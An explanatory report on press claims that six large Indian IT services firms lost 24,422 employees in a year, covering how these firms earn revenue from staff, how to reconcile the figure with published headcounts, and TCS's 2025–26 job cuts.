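# The reported loss of 24,422 employees at six large Indian IT firms

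## How Indian IT services firms turn staff into revenue

India's information technology (IT) services firms build, run and maintain software and computer systems for other organisations, most of them companies in the United States and Europe. The largest firms employ hundreds of thousands of people, and for about three decades they grew mainly by hiring more. In October 2026, press reports citing the staffing firm Xpheno said that six of them had together lost 24,422 employees in a year. The reports named artificial intelligence (AI) and cost-cutting among the key reasons. The six are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how these firms earn money from their staff and the several ways in which people join and leave a payroll.

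### The six firms

LTIMindtree now trades as LTM. It announced the new brand on 11 February 2026 (LTIMindtree, 2026), and its legal name became LTM Limited on 17 March (Dubey, 2026, *LTIMindtree Renamed as LTM Limited Following Receipt of Fresh Certificate of Incorporation*). The name on its stock exchange listing changed on 17 April (National Stock Exchange of India, 2026, *Change in name of LTIMindtree Limited*).

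The Indian financial year runs from April to March, so FY26 ended on 31 March 2026. The FY26 figures below come from TCS (2026), Infosys' *Fact Sheet* (2026), HCLTech's *Q4 & Annual FY 2026 Investor Release* (2026), Wipro (2026) and Tech Mahindra's *Outcome of Board Meeting of the Company* (2026).

| Firm | What it sells | FY26 revenue | Where its revenue comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | IT, consulting, business and engineering services | $30.0bn | North America 48.6%, UK 17.4%, continental Europe 15.4%, India 5.9% |
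| Infosys | IT services and consulting | $20.2bn | North America 55.7%, Europe 32.6%, India 2.6% (January–March 2026) |
| HCLTech | IT and business services (74%), engineering (17%), its own software (9.5%) | $14.7bn | US 56.3%, Europe 27.8%, India 3.2% (services only) |
| Wipro | IT services and consulting | $10.5bn (IT services) | Americas 62.4%, Europe 26.5%, Asia-Pacific, Middle East and Africa 11.1% |
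| Tech Mahindra | IT, business-process, engineering and network services | $6.4bn | Americas 49.8%, Europe 25.8%, elsewhere 24.4% |
| LTM | IT services | not shown | not shown |

The industry as a whole earns 80–90% of its revenue from the US and Europe, according to *Indian IT Services Industry* (2026) by the credit-rating agency ICRA.

### Selling cheaper hours

Suppose a bank in New York needs someone to maintain its payments software. Kashish, a writer for the Indian brokerage Zerodha, describes how an Indian IT firm makes money from such work. The work costs $150 an hour in New York. The firm gives it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, and keeps the difference between what the client pays and what the engineers cost. It grows by adding more engineers.

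Some staff work "onsite", outside India and near the client, while the rest work "offshore". At Infosys, onsite work made up 22.8% of effort in January–March 2026.

The accounts of the largest firm give an idea of how much of the difference survives as profit. Out of every dollar that TCS (2026) earned in FY26, about 61 cents went on the cost of delivering the work and 16 cents on selling, administration and some one-off charges. That left 23 cents of operating profit. (TCS's headline margin of 25% leaves the one-off items out.)

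Exchange rates also affect profit, because the firms earn largely in foreign currency and pay their staff in India in rupees. Wipro earned 61% of its FY26 revenue in US dollars and 5% in rupees. When the rupee weakens, the same dollar contract covers more Indian wages, so profit can rise even if the work and the number of people doing it stay the same.

### The revenue formula

For work that a firm sells by the hour, revenue follows from four numbers:

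revenue = headcount × utilisation × hours × hourly rate

Headcount is the number of employees a firm reports on the last day of a quarter. Utilisation is the share of those employees, or of their working time, that goes to client work. Hours are one employee's working hours in the period.

A hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, 80% utilisation, 2,000 working hours per employee a year and an average rate of $30 an hour earns 1,000 × 0.8 × 2,000 × $30, or $48 million a year. If it hires 100 more people and finds work for them at the same utilisation, revenue rises by $4.8 million. If it raises utilisation to 85% instead, revenue rises by $3 million without any hiring. At 85% utilisation, it could also earn the original $48 million with about 941 employees, so its workforce can shrink by about 6% while clients buy the same number of hours.

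The invented firm's revenue of $48,000 per employee is close to the real figures. ICRA's *Indian IT Services Industry* (2024) found that revenue per employee at the five firms other than LTM stayed at around $50,000 from FY20 to FY24, so every $100 million of revenue needed about 2,000 people. Because this ratio was so stable, investors long treated hiring as a guide to future sales. Dividing the five firms' FY26 revenue by their headcount in March 2026 gives about $53,000, with Wipro and Tech Mahindra near $43,000 and HCLTech near $65,000. HCLTech's figure is higher partly because it also sells software licences, which need far fewer people per dollar of revenue than services do.

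Firms do not all calculate utilisation the same way, so their published rates can't always be compared directly. For January–March 2026, Infosys reported 83.0% excluding trainees and 79.7% including them. Trainees are paid but bring in no client revenue, so a large intake lowers the second figure for some months.

### What changes under a fixed price

The formula fits a time-and-materials contract, in which the client pays for the hours worked. Under a fixed-price or outcome-based contract the client pays an agreed sum for a result, however many people it takes. Headcount then drops out of the revenue side and matters only as a cost:

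profit before overheads = agreed price − headcount × cost per employee

A hypothetical one-year project illustrates the difference in incentives. The firm expects it to need 100 full-time people, each costing $30,000 and billable for 2,000 hours at $30 an hour. With 100 people, the project would bring in $6 million if billed by the hour, and the fixed price is also $6 million. The table shows what remains after staff costs if the project needs fewer or more people than expected.

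| People the project needs | Left over when the client pays by the hour | Left over at a fixed price of $6m |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $2.4m | $3.6m |
| 100 | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| 120 | $3.6m | $2.4m |

A firm that bills by the hour loses money when it becomes more efficient, unless it can place the 20 spare people with another client. A firm paid a fixed price keeps the saving, at least until the contract comes up for renewal and the client asks for a share. But it can also lose money if the work overruns, and Wipro lists time and cost overruns on fixed-price contracts among the risks it discloses to investors.

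Fixed pricing is not new, and its share of Wipro's IT services revenue (excluding its digital operations business) fell from 56.6% in FY25 to 54.3% in FY26. Some newer variants further weaken the link between price and hours worked. Kashish describes "pod" pricing, in which the client pays for a small team as a unit, and quotes Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, as expecting outcome-based and pod-based deals to spread. Sanghrajka did not think the whole model would change within a year or so.

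### Pyramid and bench

Wages are the largest cost, so the mix of junior and senior people matters almost as much as their number. The traditional mix is a pyramid, with many junior employees, fewer managers and very few senior people. At its base are freshers, new graduates in their first job, whom firms usually hire from college campuses. Entry-level pay has stuck at about ₹300,000–350,000 a year, according to Neeti Sharma, who heads the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, in Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs Signal Collapse of IT Sector's Traditional Talent Pyramid*. ICRA put the average cost of an employee at ₹2.37 million in FY24. A fresher's pay is roughly a seventh of that, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the average includes senior people and staff abroad. Each new intake lowers the average cost of a team, and when intakes stop, the average rises as the existing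 staff gain seniority.

This has already happened to some extent. Xpheno estimated in early 2025 that 17 Indian IT firms employed about 695,500 people with five to thirteen years of experience and about 530,150 freshers, entry-level staff and junior engineers. Its co-founder Kamal Karanth spoke of a "big, fat middle layer", according to Outlook Business. A firm with more mid-level than junior staff has a reason to cut mid-level jobs even if client demand doesn't fall.

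The bench consists of employees whom a firm pays but has not currently assigned to a client's project. It lets the firm staff a new contract within days, but these employees bring in no revenue while they wait. Sharma says that the average wait fell from 80–90 days to 45–60, and then to 30–40 by mid-2025. That year TCS required staff to spend at least 225 business days out of every twelve months on assigned work, and warned that long gaps would harm pay, careers and "continuity of employment". A short bench raises utilisation, but it also leaves fewer spare staff to absorb changes in client demand, so those changes affect hiring and headcount sooner.

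### Why a net fall is not a count of layoffs

Attrition is the share of staff who leave in twelve months. Some firms count only those who leave by choice, and some exclude their business-process staff, so rates from different firms are not exactly comparable. The published rates for FY26 mostly fall between 12% and 14%. If the 12.6% rate Infosys reports for its IT services staff applied to the whole firm, about 40,000 employees would resign from Infosys alone in a year, compared with the reported loss of 24,422 across all six firms.

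Firms replace most of these leavers, and what they publish is the result after all the coming and going:

closing headcount = opening headcount + hires + staff gained by acquisition − voluntary exits − dismissals

Retirements and the sale of a business also take people off the payroll, usually in smaller numbers. The net addition is closing headcount minus opening headcount, so it is negative when a firm shrinks. A firm might start the year with 100,000 people, of whom 13,000 resign and 1,000 are dismissed. If it hires 9,000, it ends with 95,000, and dismissals explain at most a fifth of the net fall of 5,000. If it hires 16,000, it grows by 2,000. The firm dismisses 1,000 people in both cases, but in the second a reader can't tell from the headcount that anyone lost their job.

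HCLTech hired 1,984 freshers in April–June 2025, but its headcount still fell by 269, according to Outlook Business. TCS's headcount fell by 19,755 in the next quarter, Reuters' *India's TCS beats quarterly revenue estimates, sees better growth in H2* (2025) reported, after the company announced in July that it would cut about 12,200 jobs. FilingReader (2025) puts TCS's involuntary exits at 1% of the workforce. TCS had 613,069 employees at the end of June, according to Zee Business' *TCS Q4FY26 Results* (2026), so 1% is about 6,100 people, or a little under a third of the net fall. The rest is voluntary departures minus new hires. This split is rough because the 1% is a rounded figure from a brief secondary summary and may not refer to that quarter.

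Voluntary and involuntary exits are also harder to separate than the identity implies. Someone who resigns after weeks on the bench, under a rule like the one at TCS, may well be counted as a voluntary leaver.

Acquisitions can distort headcount figures in the opposite direction, because they add staff without creating jobs. For these firms the effect is often small. CRN India's *TCS sets course to become the world's largest AI-led technology services company* reported that one TCS purchase in the US added just over 100 people.

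### Growth, surge and slowdown

For most of its history, the industry had little reason to study the subtracted terms in that identity. Demand rose, firms hired, and by Kashish's figure the listed companies built an export business worth more than $250 billion. Growth accelerated during the pandemic as clients rushed to move their operations online. In April–June 2021, the combined revenue of the five firms that ICRA tracks grew 20.4% from a year earlier. Many staff left for better offers, with attrition peaking at about 23% in early 2022, so firms hired both to grow and to replace those who had left. By Sharma's figures, fresher hiring across the whole sector reached about 600,000 in FY22 and fell to around 250,000 the following year.

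Two sources count the net additions of the same five firms:

| Year | ICRA (sum of quarters) | Outlook Business |
|---|---|---|
| FY21 | +86,631 | +87,000 |
| FY22 | +348,772 | +270,000 |
| FY23 | +85,555 | +84,000 |
| FY24 | −69,167 | −70,000 |
| FY25 | +22,495 (first half only) | +9,500 |

The two counts agree closely for FY21, FY23 and FY24 but differ widely for FY22. ICRA's total for that year includes 124,498 additions in October–December 2021, nearly double the previous quarter's figure. That looks like an error, and 270,000 is probably the safer number for the year, though both counts show a very large surge.

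The firms were left with more staff than they could use. From late 2022, inflation and higher interest rates led clients in the US and Europe to postpone nonessential projects, and revenue growth had fallen to roughly zero by late 2023. The firms put their surplus staff to work before recruiting more, and they had fewer leavers to replace as attrition settled at around 13%. Headcount fell for seven quarters in a row. The FY24 drop alone, at about 70,000 for five firms, is nearly three times the loss reported for six firms in October 2026. ICRA attributed the decline to weak demand and overhiring, and in December 2024 it still expected the productivity effects of generative AI to become visible only over the following few years. These firms can evidently shed staff on a large scale with little contribution from AI. After a partial recovery in FY25, the same five firms' published headcounts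 fell again in FY26, by about 7,000 in total.

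## What the 24,422 counts, and what the firms' own figures show

Xpheno's figure doesn't match the firms' published headcounts. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the five largest of the six firms grew by a combined 6,000 people or so, and the sixth, LTM, is too small for its losses to turn that gain into a loss of 24,422. Xpheno must therefore have counted something other than the change in the six firms' total headcount over those twelve months. Its exact scope is unknown, but the published headcounts make some explanations much more likely than others.

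### What Xpheno reported

Mathrubhumi, a Malayalam-language newspaper, reported on the data on 22 October 2026 under a headline that means roughly "Leading tech companies cut staff numbers; demand for people with special expertise". According to the summary, the companies have reduced staff in IT and engineering functions. According to the page's English title, staff numbers fell 3% "in 2026" and exits outpaced new hires. These details don't establish which months Xpheno compared, whether it counted staff in India or worldwide, or where it got the data.

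The wording also differs between the two languages. The English title refers to exits, which at these firms are mostly resignations, while the Malayalam summary says more people are losing jobs than finding them. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) similarly says TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025. But Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025) had already pointed out that the drop of 19,755 employees behind that figure included people who left voluntarily.

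That week, Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that overall IT hiring had declined by 3%. Her figure doesn't corroborate Xpheno's 3%, because hiring can fall while headcount rises.

### Five firms, quarter by quarter

The table shows headcount at the end of each quarter, mostly from press accounts of the firms' results.

| Firm | Sep 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | Change over the year |
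|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 582,163 | about 584,500 | 593,798 | 598,056 | +4,742 |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 337,034 | about 328,000 | 328,062 | 332,542 | +551 |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 226,379 | 227,181 | 223,889 | 230,339 | +3,699 |
| Wipro | about 235,500 | about 242,000 | – | – | about 236,500 | about +1,000 |
| Tech Mahindra | 152,714 | 149,616 | 147,623 | 146,760 | 148,688 | −4,026 |

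The TCS figures come from Republic World's *TCS Reports Sharp Headcount Drop of Nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26*, The Mainstream (2026) and IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). The Infosys figures come from Deccan Herald (2025) and EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). All five HCLTech figures are in IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The Tech Mahindra row combines figures from People Matters' *Tech Mahindra’s headcount falls by 3,098 in Q3* and Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* (2026).

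Several entries come from adding or subtracting a reported quarterly change. TCS employed 607,979 people in March 2025. Inshorts' *India's top 5 IT companies record 7,000 net job cuts in FY26* reports that TCS's headcount fell by 23,460 over the following year, which leaves about 584,500. Wipro's September 2026 figure is the least direct, because it is the five-firm total, worked out below, minus the figures for the other four firms.

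Headcounts swung widely within the year. TCS lost 11,151 employees in October–December 2025, then added 15,893 over the next nine months. Infosys grew by 5,043 in the December quarter, lost about 9,000 in the following six months, and recovered half of that by September. HCLTech added 6,450 in July–September 2026, its most in 16 quarters, after losing 3,292 the quarter before. Tech Mahindra shrank for three quarters before adding 1,928. Wipro, by contrast, gained 6,529 in the December quarter and, Business Standard reported, shrank sharply in July–September 2026.

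### Adding up the year

Newspapers give different totals for the same five firms. For October–December 2025, People Matters reported a combined fall of 2,174, while TelecomLive's *IT headcount flattens as delivery models reset* reported 2,938. The totals differ because Tech Mahindra's whole workforce fell by 3,098, but its core IT workforce fell by 2,334. The other four firms together gained 160 people, so the combined fall is 2,938 using the first figure and 2,174 using the second. Singh's *Top Indian IT firms see net loss of nearly 3,000 employees* gives a third total of 2,977, which is only 39 more than TelecomLive's but has no such obvious explanation.

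There are also two totals for FY26. Inshorts and Policy Circle's *IT hiring slowdown signals structural reset* both have the five firms losing 6,981 people, whereas IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000* has them losing 7,389. For the first half of that year, Business Standard gives a gain of 3,097 and Deccan Herald a gain of 2,686. (Deccan Herald attaches its number to the July–September quarter, but compares it with a half-year, so it is almost certainly a half-year figure.)

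The gaps between the two pairs are 408 and 411. Both measurements start in March 2025, so the likeliest cause is that some newspapers used an opening headcount about 410 higher than others did. That discrepancy disappears from the year to September 2026, provided that the two figures in each pair stay together:

| Five firms combined | Lower opening headcount | Higher opening headcount |
|---|---|---|
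| FY26 (April 2025–March 2026) | −6,981 | −7,389 |
| Subtract April–September 2025 | +3,097 | +2,686 |
| Leaves October 2025–March 2026 | −10,078 | −10,075 |
| Add April–September 2026 | +16,055 | +16,055 |
| Year to September 2026 | **+5,977** | **+5,980** |

Mixing the pairs, by using −7,389 for the full year and +3,097 for the half, would give +5,569 instead. Either way, the gain is only about 0.4% of a combined workforce of roughly 1.54 million.

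The 16,055 is the weakest input. In the same Business Standard article, Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, gives a net addition of 11,000–12,000 for the first half of FY27. The article doesn't explain the difference. With his range, the five firms would still have grown by roughly 900 to 1,900 people over the year.

For the six firms together to have lost 24,422 people, LTM, the remaining firm, would have had to lose about 30,400. It had about 86,000 employees in September 2025, so that would have been more than a third of its workforce. Bloomberg called a 3.2% quarterly fall at TCS the company's steepest cut ever, and a percentage fall ten times as large at LTM would hardly have gone unnoticed.

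### Could it be a different twelve months?

The change in TCS's headcount depends heavily on the dates chosen. It fell by 19,271 in the year to June 2026 but rose by 4,742 in the year to September 2026. The earlier period includes the record drop of July–September 2025, and the later one begins just after it.

Moving the year back by one quarter for all five firms replaces July–September 2026 with July–September 2025. TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra together added 17,116 people in the 2026 quarter. In the 2025 quarter, TCS lost 19,755 and Infosys gained 8,203. Applying these changes to the starting figure of +5,977 gives a loss of about 22,700 in the year to June 2026.

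But 22,700 overstates the loss for the year to June. It omits growth at HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra in July–September 2025 and includes Wipro's decline in July–September 2026. The true loss was therefore well below 22,700, and even further from Xpheno's figure.

Other periods fit the 24,422 figure less well. The five firms lost about 7,000 people in FY26. They gained about 8,900 between December 2025 and September 2026, which is the relevant period if "in 2026" in Mathrubhumi's title means the calendar year so far.

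According to Inshorts, only two of the five firms shrank in FY26, TCS by 23,460 employees and Tech Mahindra by 1,108. Their combined loss of 24,568 is 146 more than Xpheno's total of 24,422, but the near match may well be chance. Adding only those two losses leaves out the growth at Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, so the sum is not the combined change for the group. Mathrubhumi's description of IT and engineering functions also suggests that Xpheno's total is a different kind of count.

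### Could it leave out acquisitions?

Staff whom the firms gained by buying other companies made a difference in FY26. Visit In Rajasthan's *Tech wreck* reported that the top five had made just 17 net hires in nine months, compared with 17,764 in the same months a year earlier. It added that at some firms recent acquisitions had propped up the totals, and that without them net additions would have been flat or negative. (The quarterly figures above give 159 instead of 17, which doesn't alter the point.)

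So growth of 6,000 over the year to September 2026 could conceal a fall in the firms' original workforce. To reach −24,422, however, a count would have to exclude about 30,000 acquired people, assuming that LTM's headcount barely changed. Excluding the whole combined gain of 11,572 at Infosys and Wipro in the December quarter would leave the five firms down by about 5,600. This is not a strict limit, because an acquisition can add more people than the net gain shows if other staff leave at the same time. Still, 30,000 people is the size of a substantial IT services company, and much of the later growth came from sources other than acquisitions. HCLTech took on 6,136 new graduates in July–September 2026, nearly as many people as its net addition.

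### Could it cover only India, or only engineers?

The published headcounts are worldwide, so staff in India could have fallen while staff abroad increased. For Xpheno's number to be right, the five firms would have to have added about 30,000 people outside India. Infosys does 22.8% of its work onsite. If the same share of the five firms' staff is abroad, they have around 350,000 people there, and that group would have had to grow by nearly 9% in a year.

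An India-only count could well look weaker than the global one, but a gap of 30,000 would be surprising. Business Standard reports that tougher US visa policies have pushed the firms to hire more people locally, but it describes this as part-time hiring in connection with rising subcontractor costs, and subcontractors don't normally count towards headcount. The same article cites UnearthInsight's estimate that new graduates made up 60–65% of net additions. Firms recruit most of these graduates from Indian campuses.

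Counting only technical staff changes little, at least with the categories that firms publish. Infosys had 314,508 software professionals in September 2026 and 18,034 people in sales and support, according to EconoTimes. Of the 4,480 people it added that quarter, 4,469 were software professionals. At Tech Mahindra, as the conflicting December totals showed, counting only core IT staff instead of the whole workforce changes the quarterly loss by 764 people. But Xpheno may define IT and engineering functions much more narrowly and leave out the large business-process operations, where staff handle clients' customer calls, claims or payroll.

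### What the 3% implies

The 3% figure also helps test these explanations. If it describes the same fall as the 24,422, Xpheno counted about 814,000 employees before the fall, or between about 698,000 and 977,000 if the 3% was rounded from anything between 2.5% and 3.5%. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech alone employed 1.15 million people in September 2025. All six firms employed about 1.63 million, and 24,422 is 1.5% of that.

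Xpheno therefore seems to have counted roughly half of the six firms' staff. Different dates can't explain this, because the payrolls were well above a million throughout, and neither can leaving out acquisitions. Limiting the count to India would reduce the base to about 1.25 million if all six firms had the same share of staff there as Infosys, and a loss of 24,422 would be 2% of that. Excluding sales and support as well would remove perhaps another 5%. Xpheno must also have left out either a large group of employees or many individuals whom its data source doesn't capture.

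The 814,000 estimate is valid only if the 3% and the 24,422 cover the same companies and the same period.

### Payrolls or online profiles?

Xpheno's earlier work hints at its method. The journalists Das and Shinde reported its finding that more than 7,700 professionals with over 15 years' experience had left seven firms, the six plus Cognizant, in twelve months. Xpheno put the full "talent pool" of such professionals at 205,000. It also found that 43% of those who left had gone to another large or mid-sized IT firm, 48% to senior roles at global capability centres (offices in India that foreign companies own and staff themselves), and the rest elsewhere. It was unclear how many had been laid off.

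IT firms don't publish the next employer of everyone who leaves. Finding out requires following individual careers. Profiles on networking sites such as LinkedIn are an obvious source, and recruiters' databases of CVs would also work. LinkedIn classifies its members by job function, and its categories include "Engineering" and "Information Technology", which resembles the description in Mathrubhumi. This shows that Xpheno has produced workforce estimates that nobody could assemble from quarterly results, but it doesn't prove that the company used profiles for the October figure. Xpheno's other regular series, which People Matters has covered, counts job openings, so it can't yield a fall in headcount.

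A count based on profiles would explain the small base, since not everybody has a profile or keeps it up to date. It could also turn a small gain into a loss. An engineer who moves to a better job has good reason to update a profile within days, while a new graduate in training may take months to list an employer or may have no profile at all. HCLTech's 6,136 graduates and the roughly 10,000 hired by TCS (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*) all joined in the quarter just before Xpheno's figure appeared. (TCS's net gain was 4,258, as the article's text says; the headline figure is a slip.) A profile count can also miss losses, because people who lose their jobs sometimes leave the old employer on their profile while they look for work.

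For slow updating to explain the whole gap, about 30,000 recent joiners would have to be missing from the count. That is a lot, even for an industry in which TCS and Infosys alone plan to take on 45,000 graduates in FY27. But a count weighted towards experienced staff could show a real fall that isn't visible in total headcount. Sharma told Business Standard that firms were hiring fewer replacements than the number of people they were laying off, particularly among those with five to twelve years of experience in application maintenance, manual testing and infrastructure support. If firms are adding graduates faster than they are losing people in this group, total headcount can grow slightly while a sample with few graduates shrinks by 3%.

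## Planned job cuts at TCS and its rivals

In July 2025 TCS announced about 12,000 job cuts. *Indian IT's Trust Deficit Widens as TCS Wields the Axe* (Krishnadevan, 2025) called them the largest layoff in the history of Indian IT. TCS had completed the programme by April 2026, and it made most of the known dismissals before October 2025. The dismissals can therefore explain little of a fall in headcount measured over the year to September 2026. They explain part of the much larger drop in TCS's headcount in FY26, but less of it than many press reports imply.

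### From announcement to completion

TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, confirmed the planned job cuts in an interview with the news site Moneycontrol. They would affect roughly 2% of the company's global workforce, mainly at middle and senior levels, according to Business Today's *TCS to cut 2% workforce by FY26, cites AI disruption* (2025). TCS's last notable cuts were in 2012, when it let about 2,500 people go for underperformance, People Matters reported.

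At TCS, trainees start at grade Y, engineers move up from C1 to C5, and top executives rank above them, according to *Costly Mid-Layer Faces IT Layoff Axe* (Das and Shinde, 2025). The company usually treats everyone from C3 upwards as senior. The cuts fell mainly on employees at C5 and above, including people in their late 40s and 50s. These employees typically have more than two decades of experience, often at a single company. Some junior staff also lost their jobs, particularly those who had spent a long time without a project, according to Business Today (2025).

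A month before the announcement, TCS had begun requiring employees to spend at least 225 weekdays a year on assigned work, which left them at most about 35 weekdays, or seven weeks, without an assignment. Outlook Business reported that unassigned staff had to come into the office and train for four to six hours a day, and that they were mainly responsible for finding their next project.

On TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2025) in October, the new head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, said that the company was releasing mid-level and senior employees for whom it couldn't find a role matching their seniority. TCS counted these releases separately from dismissals under its ordinary bench and performance policies, so the programme's total doesn't cover everyone who lost a job.

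TCS gave the employees it released severance pay, counselling and help finding other work. In July–September 2025, it released about 1% of its workforce and set aside ₹11.35 billion for severance, an average of about ₹1.85 million per person released. Kunnumal called the terms better than the industry standard.

On 9 April 2026, Krithivasan told analysts during TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026) that the company had completed the restructuring.

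### How many people the programme removed

The table compares the programme with the change in total headcount. The October–December releases come from TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2026), and the full-year charge from Angel One's *TCS Reports ₹10,000 Crore Jump in Employee Costs for FY26* (2026).

| Period | Released under the programme | Restructuring charge | Net change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
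| April–June 2025 | – | – | +5,090 |
| July–September 2025 | about 6,000 | ₹11.35bn | −19,755 |
| October–December 2025 | about 1,800 | about ₹2.5bn | −11,151 |
| January–March 2026 | – | none | +2,356 |
| FY26 | at least 7,800 | ₹13.9bn | −23,460 |

TCS may never have released 12,000 people. In January 2026 Kunnumal expected releases to continue into the next quarter, but said the company was not pursuing a number. The finance chief, Samir Seksaria, reported no further one-off charge for January–March. The earlier releases cost between ₹1.4 million and ₹1.85 million each, so releasing another 4,300 people would have cost ₹6–8 billion. According to Angel One, TCS had used all but about ₹1.2 billion of its restructuring charge by the end of March. Unless the last releases were unusually cheap, the total was probably nearer to 8,000 than to 12,000. The Press Trust of India, in a report carried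 by TaxTMI, said the plan to lay off about 12,000 people "has ended", but that doesn't mean TCS laid off that many.

The figure of nearly 20,000 layoffs is the net fall in TCS's headcount in July–September 2025, which includes voluntary exits. The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the brokerage Zerodha, seems to make the same mistake. It wrote that TCS had fired about 3% of its workforce in a year, which is much closer to the net fall in that one quarter than to the number of employees TCS is known to have released.

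The annual fall of 23,460 is an even poorer measure of dismissals. People Matters reported that TCS took on around 44,000 trainees in FY26. For headcount to fall by 23,460 despite that intake, at least 67,000 people must have left, so the 8,000 or so releases were no more than about 12% of departures.

### What removing a manager saves

TCS had employee costs of ₹1,549.9 billion on revenue of ₹2,670.2 billion in FY26, according to BasisPoint Insight's *TCS Reports ₹137.8 Billion March Quarter Profit, Declares ₹31 Final Dividend*. These costs were 58% of revenue and averaged about ₹2.6 million per employee, compared with entry-level pay of ₹300,000–350,000.

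A hypothetical team shows how much it matters which employees a firm cuts. The team brings in ₹40 million in revenue a year and has three managers who cost ₹3 million each, ten engineers who cost ₹1.2 million each and six freshers who cost ₹350,000 each. The salaries of the managers and engineers are assumptions. Staff costs total ₹23.1 million and other costs ₹6.9 million, which leaves an operating profit of ₹10 million. The team's staff costs as a share of revenue and its 25% operating margin match those of TCS in FY26.

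| Change to the team | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ₹40m | ₹10.0m | 25.0% |
| Remove one fresher | ₹40m | ₹10.35m | 25.9% |
| Remove all six freshers | ₹40m | ₹12.1m | 30.3% |
| Remove one manager | ₹40m | ₹13.0m | 32.5% |
| Replace one manager with two freshers | ₹40m | ₹12.3m | 30.8% |
| Remove one manager for whom the client pays ₹5m | ₹35m | ₹8.0m | 22.9% |

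One manager costs as much as eight or nine freshers, so removing a manager saves more than removing every fresher in the team. With severance of ₹1.85 million, the firm recovers the cost in under eight months. This raises profit only if revenue doesn't fall, either because the client pays a fixed price or because nobody was paying for the manager's time. When the client pays for the manager, as in the last row, profit falls. A firm therefore has a financial reason to start with the managers it can't place on a project, which is how TCS described its selection.

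The effect is smaller across the whole company. If TCS removed 8,000 people at ₹3 million each, it would save ₹24 billion a year, or 0.9% of revenue, raising its operating margin by about 0.9 percentage points. TCS attributed a gain of 0.4 percentage points in July–September 2025 to "rebalancing of pyramid". For the following quarter, it reported a gain of 0.8 percentage points from productivity, the pyramid and other efficiencies combined. These gains are of a similar order to the estimate, but they can't be attributed to the dismissals alone.

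Pay rises and exchange rates moved the margin at least as much. Pay rises and higher variable pay lowered it by 70 basis points in July–September, and the pay rises lowered it by another 50 in the next quarter. Currency movements raised it by 80, 20 and 110 basis points in the last three quarters of FY26. The margin for the year rose by 70 basis points to 25%, a four-year high, even though revenue fell 2.4% after adjusting for exchange rates. This margin excludes the restructuring charge, which was about half a percent of revenue.

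TCS had also saved money on senior staff by leaving them out of the 2025 pay round, which covered about 80% of employees. From April 2026, it gave rises to everyone eligible. Seksaria said on the July earnings call that these rises had reduced the margin by 170 basis points and that the margin had dropped to 24% (TCS, *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). The rises therefore cost nearly twice the estimated saving from removing 8,000 managers. According to Angel One, total employee costs also rose by about ₹100 billion in FY26, although TCS ended the year with far fewer people.

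### Skills, AI or cost?

Krithivasan denied that AI had made these employees unnecessary. "This is not because of AI giving some 20 percent productivity gains," he told Moneycontrol, as quoted by Business Today. He blamed mismatched skills and the company's failure to find people new assignments. People Matters quotes him as saying the issue was "feasibility in deployment, not because we need less people".

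Outlook Business reported comments in which he gave AI an indirect role. He said that new technologies, particularly AI, were changing how the company worked, and that clients were organising their work around products instead of traditional projects. The industry body Nasscom made a similar argument and expected some job cuts across the sector. These statements don't contradict his denial, because a firm that runs fewer large, layered projects needs fewer people to coordinate them, even if AI can't do a coordinator's job.

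The skills explanation also has a difficulty, because TCS had given more than 550,000 employees basic training, including in AI. Krishnadevan argued that the cuts exposed "cracks in India's tech reskilling story", though a basic course may do little for a manager whose job has been to supervise others. According to Das and Shinde, IT firms have told investors that many senior employees resist change, and that they prefer younger engineers who are keener to learn AI skills.

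Slow growth probably mattered as much as skills. Pareekh Jain, who runs a consultancy, told Das and Shinde that a firm cannot promote people within the pyramid without growth. An unnamed executive at a large IT firm called the hiring of FY22 a "big mistake" that the firm was still correcting. Large outsourcing deals had also brought in more senior people, because clients often transfer their own experienced staff to the IT firm, a practice known as rebadging. When revenue shrinks, as it did at TCS in FY26, a capable manager may find no vacancy at the right level.

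Cost is the other likely reason, although TCS didn't cite it. The programme concentrated on the most expensive grades, and the company's margin figures include a gain from changes in the pyramid. TCS also kept hiring trainees by the tens of thousands, which fits Krithivasan's claim that it still needed people, but it needed cheaper and differently trained ones.

Das and Shinde also cite critics who think the firms could have avoided some of this pressure by investing more. Over ten years, IT firms returned nearly 73% of their cash profits to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, according to a Business Standard analysis, and put about 13.5% of operating cash flow into growth and expansion. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs argued that reinvestment was the only way out of several years of low growth. It is much less certain that more investment would have created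 work for the same managers.

### The dispute over forced resignations

*TCS headcount falls by nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26* (Jaswal, 2025) reported that the Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), an organisation of IT workers, accused TCS of underreporting job cuts. A union also alleged that the company was forcing people to resign, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations*. Reddit users said around 40,000 people had been let go by the end of September 2025. Kunnumal dismissed such numbers as "extremely exaggerated" and repeated that the restructuring had affected about 6,000 people. His predecessor, Milind Lakkad, had rejected rumours of 50,000 to 80,000 layoffs.

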